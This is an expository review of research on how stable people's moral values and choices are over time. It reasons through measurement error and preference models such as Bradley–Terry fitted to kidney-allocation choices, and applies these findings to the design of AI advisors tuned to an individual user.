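If a survey's reliability is 0.6 both times, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.45 to 0.75. The formula is standard, but researchers dispute the reliability figure. They usually estimate it from how closely a person's answers to several questions about the same value agree on one day. A bad mood that lowers all of the person's answers won't make them disagree, so the correction will be too small. Answers to two questions about fairness may also differ because one concerns pay and the other queues. The method then counts a real difference as error and corrects too much.

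### Moral foundations and political views

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Smith, Alford and colleagues surveyed Australian twins in about 2008 and again about two years later. They found "substantial variability" in individuals' moral foundations, the five sets of concerns in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and little evidence that these changes explained changes in political attitudes. Giubilini and colleagues, who argue that personal morality is not static, cite the study for the claims that moral foundations change significantly with experience and that political views influence moral foundations as much as the reverse.

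The first claim depends on how well the study measured the foundations. Haidt's complaint about measuring each foundation with two items comes from *Are moral foundations heritable?*, his critical review of an earlier version of this paper. Smith and colleagues used the two-item measure in the first survey and a 20-item questionnaire in the second. Haidt tested the same questions on 28,596 people who had answered a longer version online. Average reliability was 0.74 with six questions per foundation, 0.71 with four and 0.53 with two. He compares the result to using two drawings by his eight-year-old son to judge whether a mountain has moved.

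With his figures in the formula, the highest correlation we could expect in the twin study is √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61, even if nobody's foundations had changed.

However, Smith and colleagues found moderately high reliability for the short scales in their sample. Haidt attributes this to the format, which asked people how relevant various considerations were to their moral thinking. Some people rate everything as relevant, so their answers are consistent with each other even if they are a poor measure of any one foundation. After correction for unreliability, an observed correlation of 0.40 would rise to 0.65 if the true reliability of the short scales was 0.53, or to 0.57 if it was 0.70.

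Smith and colleagues also defended the two-question scores by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores based on four questions, but those four included the same two. Haidt ran the same comparison on random digits and got 0.74, so correlations at the lower end of that range are no evidence that the short scales measured anything. He is right that the twin study can't show that moral foundations are unstable, but it also can't show that they are stable, and the month-long retests of the full questionnaire are too short to settle the question.

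Poor measurement also distorts the comparison between morality and politics. The twin study measured political attitudes with 23 questions. Suppose a woman's concern for authority drives her politics. A two-question score will measure that concern poorly, so it will be a poor predictor of her later politics. The 23 political questions may partly reflect the same concern and predict her later moral answers quite well. Politics would then look like the cause because the researchers had measured it better.

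Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) argue in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that political beliefs predict moral foundations. They suggest that the psychology behind ideology may even drive moral choices that have little direct connection to politics. If so, an advisor might need to treat a change in its user's politics as a warning that its record of her other values could be out of date. But that would not make her values especially changeable. Haidt himself calls ideology "socially sticky" because it is also a public identity, and a person can become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country without changing party.

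### Basic values over three to twelve years

The better long-term evidence concerns Schwartz's basic values, only some of which are moral. One group, self-transcendence, covers concern for close friends and family (benevolence) and for all people and nature (universalism). The other groups are conservation (such as security and conformity), openness to change (such as independence), and self-enhancement (such as power). Hedonism falls between the last two.

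Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed a national sample of 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75 over three years and found that their value priorities were "highly stable". The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed a smaller group of young adults for eight years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed a representative Dutch sample seven times between 2008 and 2020, the longest of these three studies. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses German panels, one of which began in 1990.

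| Study | Participants | Time between surveys | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20–28 | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* | Germans aged 21 on average in 1990 | Successive surveys | About 0.50 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16–84 | 1–3 years | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | 12 years | 0.44 |

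The pattern in the Dutch figures is good evidence for stability, even though the figures themselves look discouraging. The average correlation was 0.53 between surveys one year apart and still 0.53 between surveys three years apart. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore probably comes from measurement error rather than drift, as with the retests of the moralized rationality scale.

A simple model gives a rough idea of the remaining drift. Suppose that reliability is constant and that people's underlying positions loosen by the same proportion every year:

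observed correlation = reliability × (yearly stability)^years

The one-year and twelve-year figures then imply a reliability of about 0.54 and a yearly stability of about 0.983. Over twelve years, the underlying correlation would be about 0.81, nearly double the observed 0.44. The model treats any real change that comes and goes within a year as error, so its results are consistent with the weekly wavering over dilemmas. But they suggest that slow drift is modest, and that an advisor whose user reviewed her entries every year or two would miss little of it.

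Vecchione and colleagues' results also suggest that the Dutch correlations are low mainly because of how values were measured. Their participants were in their twenties, when values are usually less settled, yet their scores were more stable over four years than Dutch adults' scores were over one. The samples differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that Vecchione and colleagues used a more precise questionnaire.

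Values seem to become more stable with age. Leijen and colleagues found average twelve-year correlations of 0.34 among Millennials, 0.43 in Generation X and 0.47 among baby boomers, with a slight drop to 0.40 in the oldest generation. In the German panel that began in 1990, self-transcendence values were the least stable at first but became more stable as people approached their late forties. These are the values closest to morality, so an advisor tuned to a younger user may become outdated sooner.

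Group averages also moved most among the young. When the Dutch study began, Millennials scored about 0.50 points below the oldest generation on universalism, and over twelve years they narrowed the gap by about 0.22 points. They also started almost a point higher on stimulation, the wish for excitement and novelty, and lost about two-thirds of that lead. Vecchione and colleagues found that self-transcendence, conservation and power became more important to their young adults, while achievement became less important. The movement can go the other way at younger ages. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, which followed 465 high-school students from 15 to 18, reports that benevolence became less important relative to other values.

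These surveys tend to overstate stability because some people drop out. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) started with 7,453 Australians in 2017 and had 2,875 left two years later. Those who stayed were older, valued benevolence more, and cared less about excitement and achievement than those who left. If older people's values are more settled, the remaining sample will look more stable than the population.

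### A person's own order of priorities

Leijen and colleagues also ranked each person's nine values in 2008 and again in 2020, and correlated the two rankings to measure how similar the order was. The median correlation was 0.70.

For nine values without ties, the formula for a rank correlation is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared changes in rank ÷ 120)

A correlation of 0.70 means that the squared changes in rank add up to 36, or four per value, so the typical value moved about two places up or down the list. If people had reshuffled their values at random, the typical move would have been about 3.7 places. For a quarter of people the correlation was below 0.47, and for at least one person it was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. A reversal like that is more likely to come from misreading the scale in one of the surveys than from a real change in values.

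A ranking made twelve years earlier would therefore still be a fair guide when a value near the top of someone's list conflicts with one near the bottom, but a poor guide when the two values are close together on the list. As with the other Dutch figures, some of the two-place movement is measurement error, so a better questionnaire would probably show less movement.

These surveys cannot show whether people's preferences are stable in many ordinary moral conflicts. Schwartz's theory treats honesty and helpfulness as parts of benevolence, so someone deciding whether to be frank about a friend's bad manuscript could have a stable benevolence score for twelve years while her preference between frankness and tact changed every month.

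Lake and colleagues found that the values people rank highest are the most stable. Participants repeatedly chose the most and least important values from sets of five. Over two years, a value's scores generally correlated more strongly among people who considered it important than among those who gave it little weight. Personality traits did not show this pattern. Important values may also predict behavior better. Lake and colleagues cite earlier research in which the correlation between valuing tradition and acting on it a year later was 0.63 near the top of the range of importance and 0.22 near the bottom. An advisor could therefore rely more on the values its user ranks highest than on the others.

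*The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies in which a rise in one value went with slight rises in compatible values and falls in conflicting ones. This partly answers Liu and colleagues' worry that nobody could tell how an update to one value should affect the others. If a user reports that universalism has become more important to her, an advisor could reasonably ask whether power has become less so. It should ask rather than assume, because the pattern is an average across people.

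### Life events, the pandemic and the seasons

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of 25 adult samples, found moderate to high rank-order stability even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes that did occur were small and seldom matched what theory predicted, so a marriage or a move abroad may not be a good reason for a system to schedule a review of someone's values. Parenthood is one of the exceptions, as Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values.

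The COVID-19 pandemic affected everybody at once, so it could have shifted average values without changing anyone's rank. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, in *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, followed Australian adults from before the pandemic into 2020 and found that conservation values had become more important to them. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement* reports no effect on moral foundations. The two results are compatible, because people can sensibly want more security during an epidemic without changing their minds about what is right or wrong.

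The largest study of seasonal change is *Do moral values change with the seasons?* (Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller, 2024), which analysed a decade of questionnaire answers from 232,975 Americans. Respondents endorsed loyalty, authority and purity most strongly in spring and autumn and least strongly in summer and winter, while care and fairness showed no consistent cycle. This cycle partly followed a similar one in anxiety.

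But this study surveyed different people in July and in October, so it shows that the average moves without showing how much any individual changes. Different kinds of people might also fill in a morality questionnaire in different seasons, although Hohm and colleagues found that this did not easily explain the cycle. The seasonal effect gives designers a reason to avoid comparing a user's spring answers with her summer ones, and to hesitate before treating a small fall in her loyalty score as a real change in her values.

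### Attitudes that people regard as moral

Schwartz's values are very general, and many of the views users would bring to an advisor are more specific, such as those on abortion, eating meat or the death penalty. Psychologists call an attitude "moralised" if the person holding it sees it as a matter of right and wrong, not just taste or practicality. Luttrell and Togans found in five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics that attitudes lasted longer when people saw them as moral (*The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, 2021).

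This is encouraging for tuning, because an advisor deals with those attitudes. But they could outlast views on soft drinks and still not last very long. It also doesn't show that seeing an attitude as moral makes it last, since people may come to regard a view as moral because they have held it for years.

Carnegie Mellon University describes an analysis of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in which people who used moral language were more likely to change their position over time. This was true of appeals to fairness, authority, purity and liberty, but people who argued from care or loyalty had more stable positions.

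The conflict with the surveys may be smaller than it looks. Luttrell and Togans asked people whether an attitude was moral to them, whereas the tweets only show which words people used in public. A person may use the language of fairness in an argument because she is still working out what she thinks. Vaccines were also a new topic, and the facts and rules kept changing. Still, the result matters for an advisor that learns from a user's posts and messages, because the advisor might take strong moral language as a sign of settled conviction.

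### Whether people can foresee their own change

A user who could predict how much her values would change could decide how often to review her entries. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported.

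In one study by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see now the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The researchers conclude that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes. A user who tells her AI advisor "these are my values, don't ask me again" could be making a similar mistake.

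One good objection from critics is that the gap could come from memory. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they enjoy thinking of themselves as wiser than they were. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against a separate study that followed people for about ten years, and predictions did fall short of actual change. But that check did not cover values.

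The other objection, a statistical one, is that the size of a predicted change is a poor measure of whether people think they will change. Suppose a woman is sure that her concern for tradition will shift by a point in ten years but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single prediction of her future score is her present score. A researcher who subtracts her present score from her prediction will record that she expects no change, even though she is sure there will be some.

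The Dutch panel gives another reason for doubt. If people's underlying positions are as stable as the rough estimate of 0.81 over twelve years suggests, a 50-year-old who expects her values to stay much the same is probably right. The illusion would matter more for a 20-year-old.

People also seem to have some idea of how changeable their attitudes are compared with other people's. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* introduces an 11-item scale on which people rate how stable their own attitudes are. The ratings predicted how stable their attitudes on several topics were after a delay. A designer could use such a scale to decide how often to ask a particular user to review her entries. The scale would not identify which entries will change, and a dated record of earlier answers would be a better check on that than memory.

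### Treatment preferences near the end of life

An advance directive, already used in medicine, is similar to an advisor tuned to someone's past answers. In it, a person records which treatments she would want, such as resuscitation or a ventilator, if she later becomes unable to decide. These preferences concern her own care and are only partly moral, but the stakes are real, and doctors may act on the record years later.

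*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) is a systematic review of the research. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. This is weaker evidence of stability than it may sound, because a study could pass that mark with nearly three in ten preferences changing. If people's views were settled and all of those changes came from errors in their answers, each answer would have about an 18% chance of being wrong, more than twice the rate that would explain the reversals on sacrificial dilemmas. But the gaps between answers were usually much longer than a week, so some of the changes may have been genuine.

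The differences between groups are more useful than the overall figure. Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people who had done advance care planning, which usually involves talking the options through with a doctor or family. This fits the idea that people give firmer answers to questions they have had reason to think about, though people with firm views may also be more willing to plan. A healthy user answering hypothetical questions on an advisor's set-up screen resembles the less stable group.

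Decisions to refuse treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept it. This is reassuring, because a patient can die if doctors act on an outdated refusal, whereas they can often stop a treatment she turns out not to want. The review found no consistent link between changes in patients' health and changes in their preferences, so a system that asked about preferences again only when its user fell ill would miss many changes.

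## AI models trained on one person's moral choices

An AI advisor could infer its user's values from her choices instead of asking her to state them. It could show her pairs of cases, record which option she picks, and work out how much each consideration counts for her. Researchers have tested this mainly on the question of which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Hospitals face this question, a short list of numbers can describe each patient, and people disagree about some of the items, such as past drinking. The answers are moral preferences, but not necessarily moral judgements.

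### How a model learns weights from choices

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each patient a priority score by multiplying each feature of the patient by a weight and adding the results. The bigger the gap between the two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the patient with the higher one:

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum over all features of: weight × (A's value − B's value)

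Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. One of the cases in *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), shows how this works. Patient A has waited seven years for a kidney, has no dependants, and has a 5% chance of rejecting the transplant. Patient B has waited three years, has two dependants, and has a 2% chance of rejecting it. They also differ in body weight, but suppose the user ignores that. Suppose also that her weights are 0.5 for each dependant, 0.2 for each year of waiting, and −0.1 for each percentage point of rejection risk. Then:

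0.5 × (0 − 2) + 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 × (5 − 2) = −1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.5

The model converts −0.5 into a 38% chance that she chooses A and a 62% chance that she chooses B. If her weight on waiting were 0.35 instead of 0.2, the total would be 0.1 and she would lean very slightly towards A.

The software starts with a guess for these weights, compares the model's predictions with her choices, and adjusts the weights. If she picks A when the model gave A only a 38% chance, the software raises the weight on waiting, which favoured A, and lowers the weight on dependants, which favoured B. It repeats this over all her choices until no further adjustment would make them more probable.

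The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers without any change in values. A person with these weights would give different answers to this case on two occasions about 47% of the time. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistent she is. If all the weights were doubled, she would choose B 73% of the time. An erratic person and a steady person with the same priorities would therefore get weights in the same proportions, but the erratic person's would all be smaller.

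### The same patients ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent people are on such cases. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The first study described patients by four features, and the second by five. Many people dropped out, leaving 19 in the first analysis and 52 in the second.

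The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match the answer she gives most often. These are the results of the second study:

| Repeated case | Choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy cases | Over 99% each | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Hard case 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
| Hard case 2 | 53% | 86.4% |
| Hard case 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

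People almost never changed their answers on the easy cases. On the hard ones, 12–14% of answers went against the person's usual choice, and only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six cases the same way every time.

That 12–14% is not directly comparable with the 14% of verdicts that reversed within a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose a woman chooses patient A eight times out of ten. Her response stability is 80%, so her instability is 20%. But her ten answers form 45 possible pairs, and the two answers differ in 16 of those pairs, or 36%. A reversal rate is therefore usually higher than the instability figure for the same behaviour.

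Based on a rough conversion of the published averages and the spread between participants, two answers from the same person to a hard kidney case would differ about 20% of the time. That is as high as the rate for the dilemma about diverting poisonous gas, the most changeable of the sacrificial dilemmas. This may be partly because the kidney studies made people choose a patient, whereas people who were undecided about a sacrificial dilemma could pick the midpoint of the scale. The researchers had also designed the hard kidney cases to divide people.

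### Why people changed their choices

Accidental choices don't seem to explain many of the changes. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Some may have confirmed out of habit, but if accidents had been common, people would probably have gone back more often.

Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On each hard case, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer. On the second hard case, for example, they took 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 when they didn't. The number of differences between the patients also mattered little, since one of the easy cases had as many as the hard ones.

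The best predictor of how steadily a person answered was the gap between the two patients' priority scores, calculated using weights fitted to that person's choices. On the hard cases, people with a larger gap gave steadier answers (correlation 0.54). This test is slightly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's choices, including those on the repeated cases. Someone who always chose A in a repeated case would get weights that favoured A partly for that reason. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to the other cases, and they also found that people were less stable when the scores were close.

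This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which people with fixed weights waver most when the scores are close. It also fits indifference, since a person who thinks two patients have equal claims might choose either one. Boerstler and colleagues note that her way of deciding could still be stable.

### Whether the weights change or only the answers

Repeated cases show whether answers change, but an advisor also has to handle cases it has never seen. So Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients. They did the same for a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule without a single mistake. The table gives the results for one type of model, the random forest, which combines many decision trees:

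| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 81% | 80% |
| Two different people | 75% | 73% |
| Two sessions of the simulated participant | 88% | 89% |

The simulated participant's models disagreed on more than a tenth of pairs, because 60 choices are not enough to determine a rule exactly. Real people's models disagreed more, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulated participant never made an error. A person with fixed weights who sometimes answered carelessly would also produce models that disagreed more. A better comparison would use simulated people with fixed weights who make as many errors as real participants.

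The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with others. The true gap is probably wider. The researchers compared different people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 choices, but compared each person with themselves using models trained on only one session. Models trained on less data contain more random error, which lowers their agreement.

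### Four hundred people over about a week

The 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues was much larger. It described patients by eight features: dependants, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours and the risk of rejection. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average, and six cases appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

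Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and only 132 completed all five. People who keep returning to a repetitive survey are probably more careful than those who stop, so the general public's choices may be less stable than these results suggest. The participants were members of the public choosing between invented patients. Doctors' choices might be more stable because they have practice, or less stable because they would feel more responsible for the decision.

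On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often on hard cases. If everyone had the same error rate, a person's two answers to the same case would differ about 11% of the time at the low end of that range and 32% at the high end. The true figures are somewhat lower because error rates vary between people.

Response stability also overstates the consistency of people who have answered only a few times. It measures how often a person's answers match their more common answer, so it can't fall below 50%, and chance usually pushes it higher. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers, the number that three sessions provide, would score about 66% on average. A designer who saw that score might mistake random answers for a weak preference.

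Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and measured model stability, which corrects the agreement between two models for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, their model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). This suggests, as the long-term surveys of values do, that drift explains little of the disagreement, most of which was already present after a couple of days.

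The researchers then split the participants at the middle of the range on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
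| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and changed their importance |

"Stable" here means steadier than half of this sample, so a designer can't use the label to judge whether someone is stable enough for an advisor to be tuned to them. Most people were stable on both measures or unstable on both, as we would expect if noisy answers caused much of the instability in the models. The evidence that the least stable group kept changing what mattered to them is also weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the change in these people's models, but they measured change as a running total across sessions, which could only grow.

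The people who came to rely on fewer features could have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say that the choices alone don't show which, and they want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

People's own descriptions may not settle the question either. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and these ratings matched their choices least well in the two groups with stable answers. People in those groups seem to have relied on a few features while reporting that many were important. The difference between groups was only just significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, an advisor that learned from a stable user's choices could give different advice from one that used the same user's stated values.

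### How instability affected the predictions

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. Its error rate was only 5 points higher for the least stable group, but it made more errors than the personal models in all four groups. Because it learned from everyone at once, it mostly learned what a typical participant would choose, which is a poor guide to someone with unusual priorities, even if her choices are stable. The result is a reason not to use one model for all users, but it provides little evidence about what a modern language model could do with one person's history.

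The researchers also trained a personal model on a single session and tracked its errors in later sessions. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of later comparisons when they trained the model on the first, third or fourth session, but not on the second. If the logarithms in their regression for models trained on the first session are natural, the error rate after 100 further comparisons would be about 17% for the most stable group and 30% for the least stable. Between the 10th and the 100th comparison, it would rise by about one percentage point for the most stable group and three for the least stable.

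If people's weights had stayed fixed and only random errors had varied, the models should have been as accurate at the end as at the beginning. So something probably changed, whether people's priorities or their effort. But a three-point rise is small next to the 13-point gap between the groups, most of which existed from the start. Over these few days, inconsistent answers and poorly fitting models mattered more than drift. Participants who finished took just over eight days on average, so the study can't show how fast a model would go out of date over years.

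### The best accuracy a model could reach

If a model predicts 80% of a user's moral choices, the other 20% may come from the model's errors or the user's. The error model from the repeated dilemmas helps to separate the two. In it, a person answers against her settled view with probability *e*. A model that always predicted her settled view would therefore match a share 1 − *e* of her answers. No model could do better unless her errors followed a pattern, for instance if she answered badly when tired.

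A model that simply copied one of her old answers would be right when both answers were correct and when both were wrong:

accuracy of copying = (1 − e)² + e²

If *e* is 20%, the figure at the upper end of the kidney results, knowing her settled view predicts 80% of her answers, but copying one old answer predicts only 68%. Using the majority of several old answers falls in between:

| What the model uses | e = 7.6% | e = 20% |
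|---|---|---|
| One old answer | 86% | 68% |
| The majority of three | 91% | 74% |
| The majority of five | 92% | 77% |
| Her settled view | 92% | 80% |

A model can therefore predict a person's answers better than her own last answer does. A Bradley–Terry model can do this even if she never answers the same question twice, because it estimates each weight from dozens of different cases and the errors partly cancel out.

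*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and other researchers, popularised scoring models of individual people against those people's own consistency. The researchers gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each of them would. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Many of the survey's questions are not about morality, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work for moral judgements.

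Comparing a model with the person's own retest is fairer than expecting it to be right every time, but a model can score above 100% on this scale. In the example where *e* is 20%, the person repeats her answer 68% of the time. A model that always predicted her settled view would match 80% of her answers, and so would score 80 ÷ 68, or about 118%. A model that scored 100% would be no better a guide to her view of a case than one of her old answers.

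Predictive accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a moral advisor. A model that knew her settled view perfectly would still fail to predict her answer in 20% of cases, because in those cases she makes a mistake. An advisor that also learned to predict her mistakes would be more accurate but give worse advice.

### Predicting individuals with language models

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn one person's priorities from examples. They used the answers of 132 people who had each made 40 choices about who should get a kidney. For each person, they showed eight language models 20 of the choices and asked the models to predict the other 20. They also trained two simple programs on the same 20 examples.

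| Predictor | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models | 54–64% | 51–64% |
| Decision tree | – | 77% |
| Small neural network | – | 82% |

The language models barely improved, and some got worse. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the weakest had learned almost nothing about the person.

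Dickerson and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question twice, so they could not compare these scores with people's own consistency. But if the neural network predicted 82% of answers, random errors can't have made more than about 18% of them unpredictable. The language models therefore failed mostly because of their own shortcomings, not people's instability.

One possible reason is that the models tend to give the most common answer, which would make it hard for them to imitate someone who departs from it. On a separate set of 14 cases, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of their responses. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn better from examples.

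The small neural network could not replace a language model in a general advisor. It did well because every case came as the same short list of numbers. It couldn't read a message about a friend's bad manuscript or judge how much kindness was at stake. A designer could have a language model describe each case and a simpler program learn the user's weights, but errors in the descriptions would also affect the weights.

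Forcing people to choose between two options may also hide their indecision. When a third option let people express it, for example by flipping a coin, the language models given examples predicted only 43–54% of answers, and the neural network predicted 76%. These scores are lower partly because the models had three options to choose from instead of two. But recording indecision is useful because an advisor can then see that the user has no firm preference for it to follow.

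### What a record of choices leaves out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten of them used cut-offs or other rules that simple weights can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

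A model with a single weight on waiting time treats the difference between one year and three as half as important as the difference between three years and seven. It would misrepresent a person whose rule counts only the second difference. If each session contains a different random mix of waiting times, the fitted weight will vary between sessions even though the person's rule never changes. This kind of poor fit could explain some of the model instability in the larger studies.

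People in the interviews also gave different reasons for the same choice. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that he wouldn't look after the new kidney, and others because they held him responsible for his illness. Both would choose the patient who drank less, and a model would give drinking the same negative weight for both. But if the patient had since been treated for his addiction, someone worried about the kidney might change her answer, while someone who blamed him might not. A record of choices between patients who drink different amounts doesn't show which reason the user had.

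Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, some saying that more information about the patients might change their minds. These numbers are too small to generalise from, and two of the three comparisons came from the cases on which Boerstler and colleagues had found people's judgements unstable. People may also invent tidy rules to explain choices they made by feel. Still, the interviews recorded what people were thinking when they changed their minds, which the choice data did not.

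### Asking cleverer questions

Most users would give up on an advisor that needed hundreds of answers before it was useful. Active learning reduces the number by using earlier answers to choose each new question. It often picks a close case, where the current model rates the options almost equally, because the answer to an obvious case adds little information. But Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers are least stable in close cases, so the most informative questions also get the least reliable answers.

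In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues examined this problem with simulated users, whose true weights they knew. They compared two kinds of active learning against choosing questions at random, with up to 50 questions per user.

When a simulated user changed priorities partway through the questions, the result depended on how many features each case had. With five features, the better active learning method usually recovered and overtook random questioning. In one set-up, the user switched after ten questions to considering only her most important feature, and the method overtook random questioning within ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. It had chosen its earlier questions to suit the user's old priorities.

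Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the model was badly wrong about how the user decided, for instance when she considered several features that the model couldn't see. This could realistically happen with moral problems other than kidney allocation, because no one can list all their features in advance.

The simulations with noisy answers bear on the dispute about whether people have settled values. In one version, users had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the two patients. The better active learning method learned faster than random questioning even when the errors were large. In the other version, users' weights varied randomly around a fixed average from one question to the next. Active learning then gave almost no advantage, and every method learned poorly when the variation was large.

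In the error model, simulated users have fixed weights and make random errors, which resembles the view that people's values are settled. Giving users new weights for every question is closer to Liu and colleagues' claim that people construct their values when they choose, although these simulated users still had a stable average to learn. A designer who doesn't know which description fits a user could mix random questions with targeted ones and repeat a few of them. The repeats would show how much the user's answers vary, and the random questions would keep the advisor from relying too heavily on its early estimates of the user's values.

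## Whether an advisor's advice changes the values it was tuned to

An advisor that keeps learning from its user will eventually learn from answers that its own advice has influenced. Suppose the parent with the job offer gives mixed answers about work and family, and her advisor advises her to decline. A month later she tells it that family comes first. She may have thought so all along, or she may have got the idea from the advice, and the advisor's record would look the same either way.

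### One piece of advice in one session

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report an early test of whether ChatGPT's advice changes people's moral judgments. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They chose six answers, three on each side, and showed one to each American participant before the participant judged either the side-track or the bridge version of the trolley problem. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

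The advice shifted judgements of both cases, whichever source people thought it came from. In the bridge case it changed the majority verdict, although most people normally object to pushing the man. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But their guesses about what they would have said still differed according to the advice they had read, which should not have happened if they had been able to set it aside. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

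The true effect is probably smaller than the reported one. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who correctly recalled both the source of the advice and its direction. People who ignore advice are more likely to forget it, so they were more likely to be excluded. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it, or both moved people.

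Ikeda's study in Japan, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), included a group that received no advice. Advice again shifted judgements of the side-track case, but it made no significant difference in the bridge case, where 22.5% of those without advice approved of the push. The comparison is imperfect because the group without advice answered a separate survey. Still, the result suggests that the reversed majority in the American experiment may not be typical, and that advice, like the order of the cases, has less effect on firmly held judgements.

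### Human and AI advisors compared

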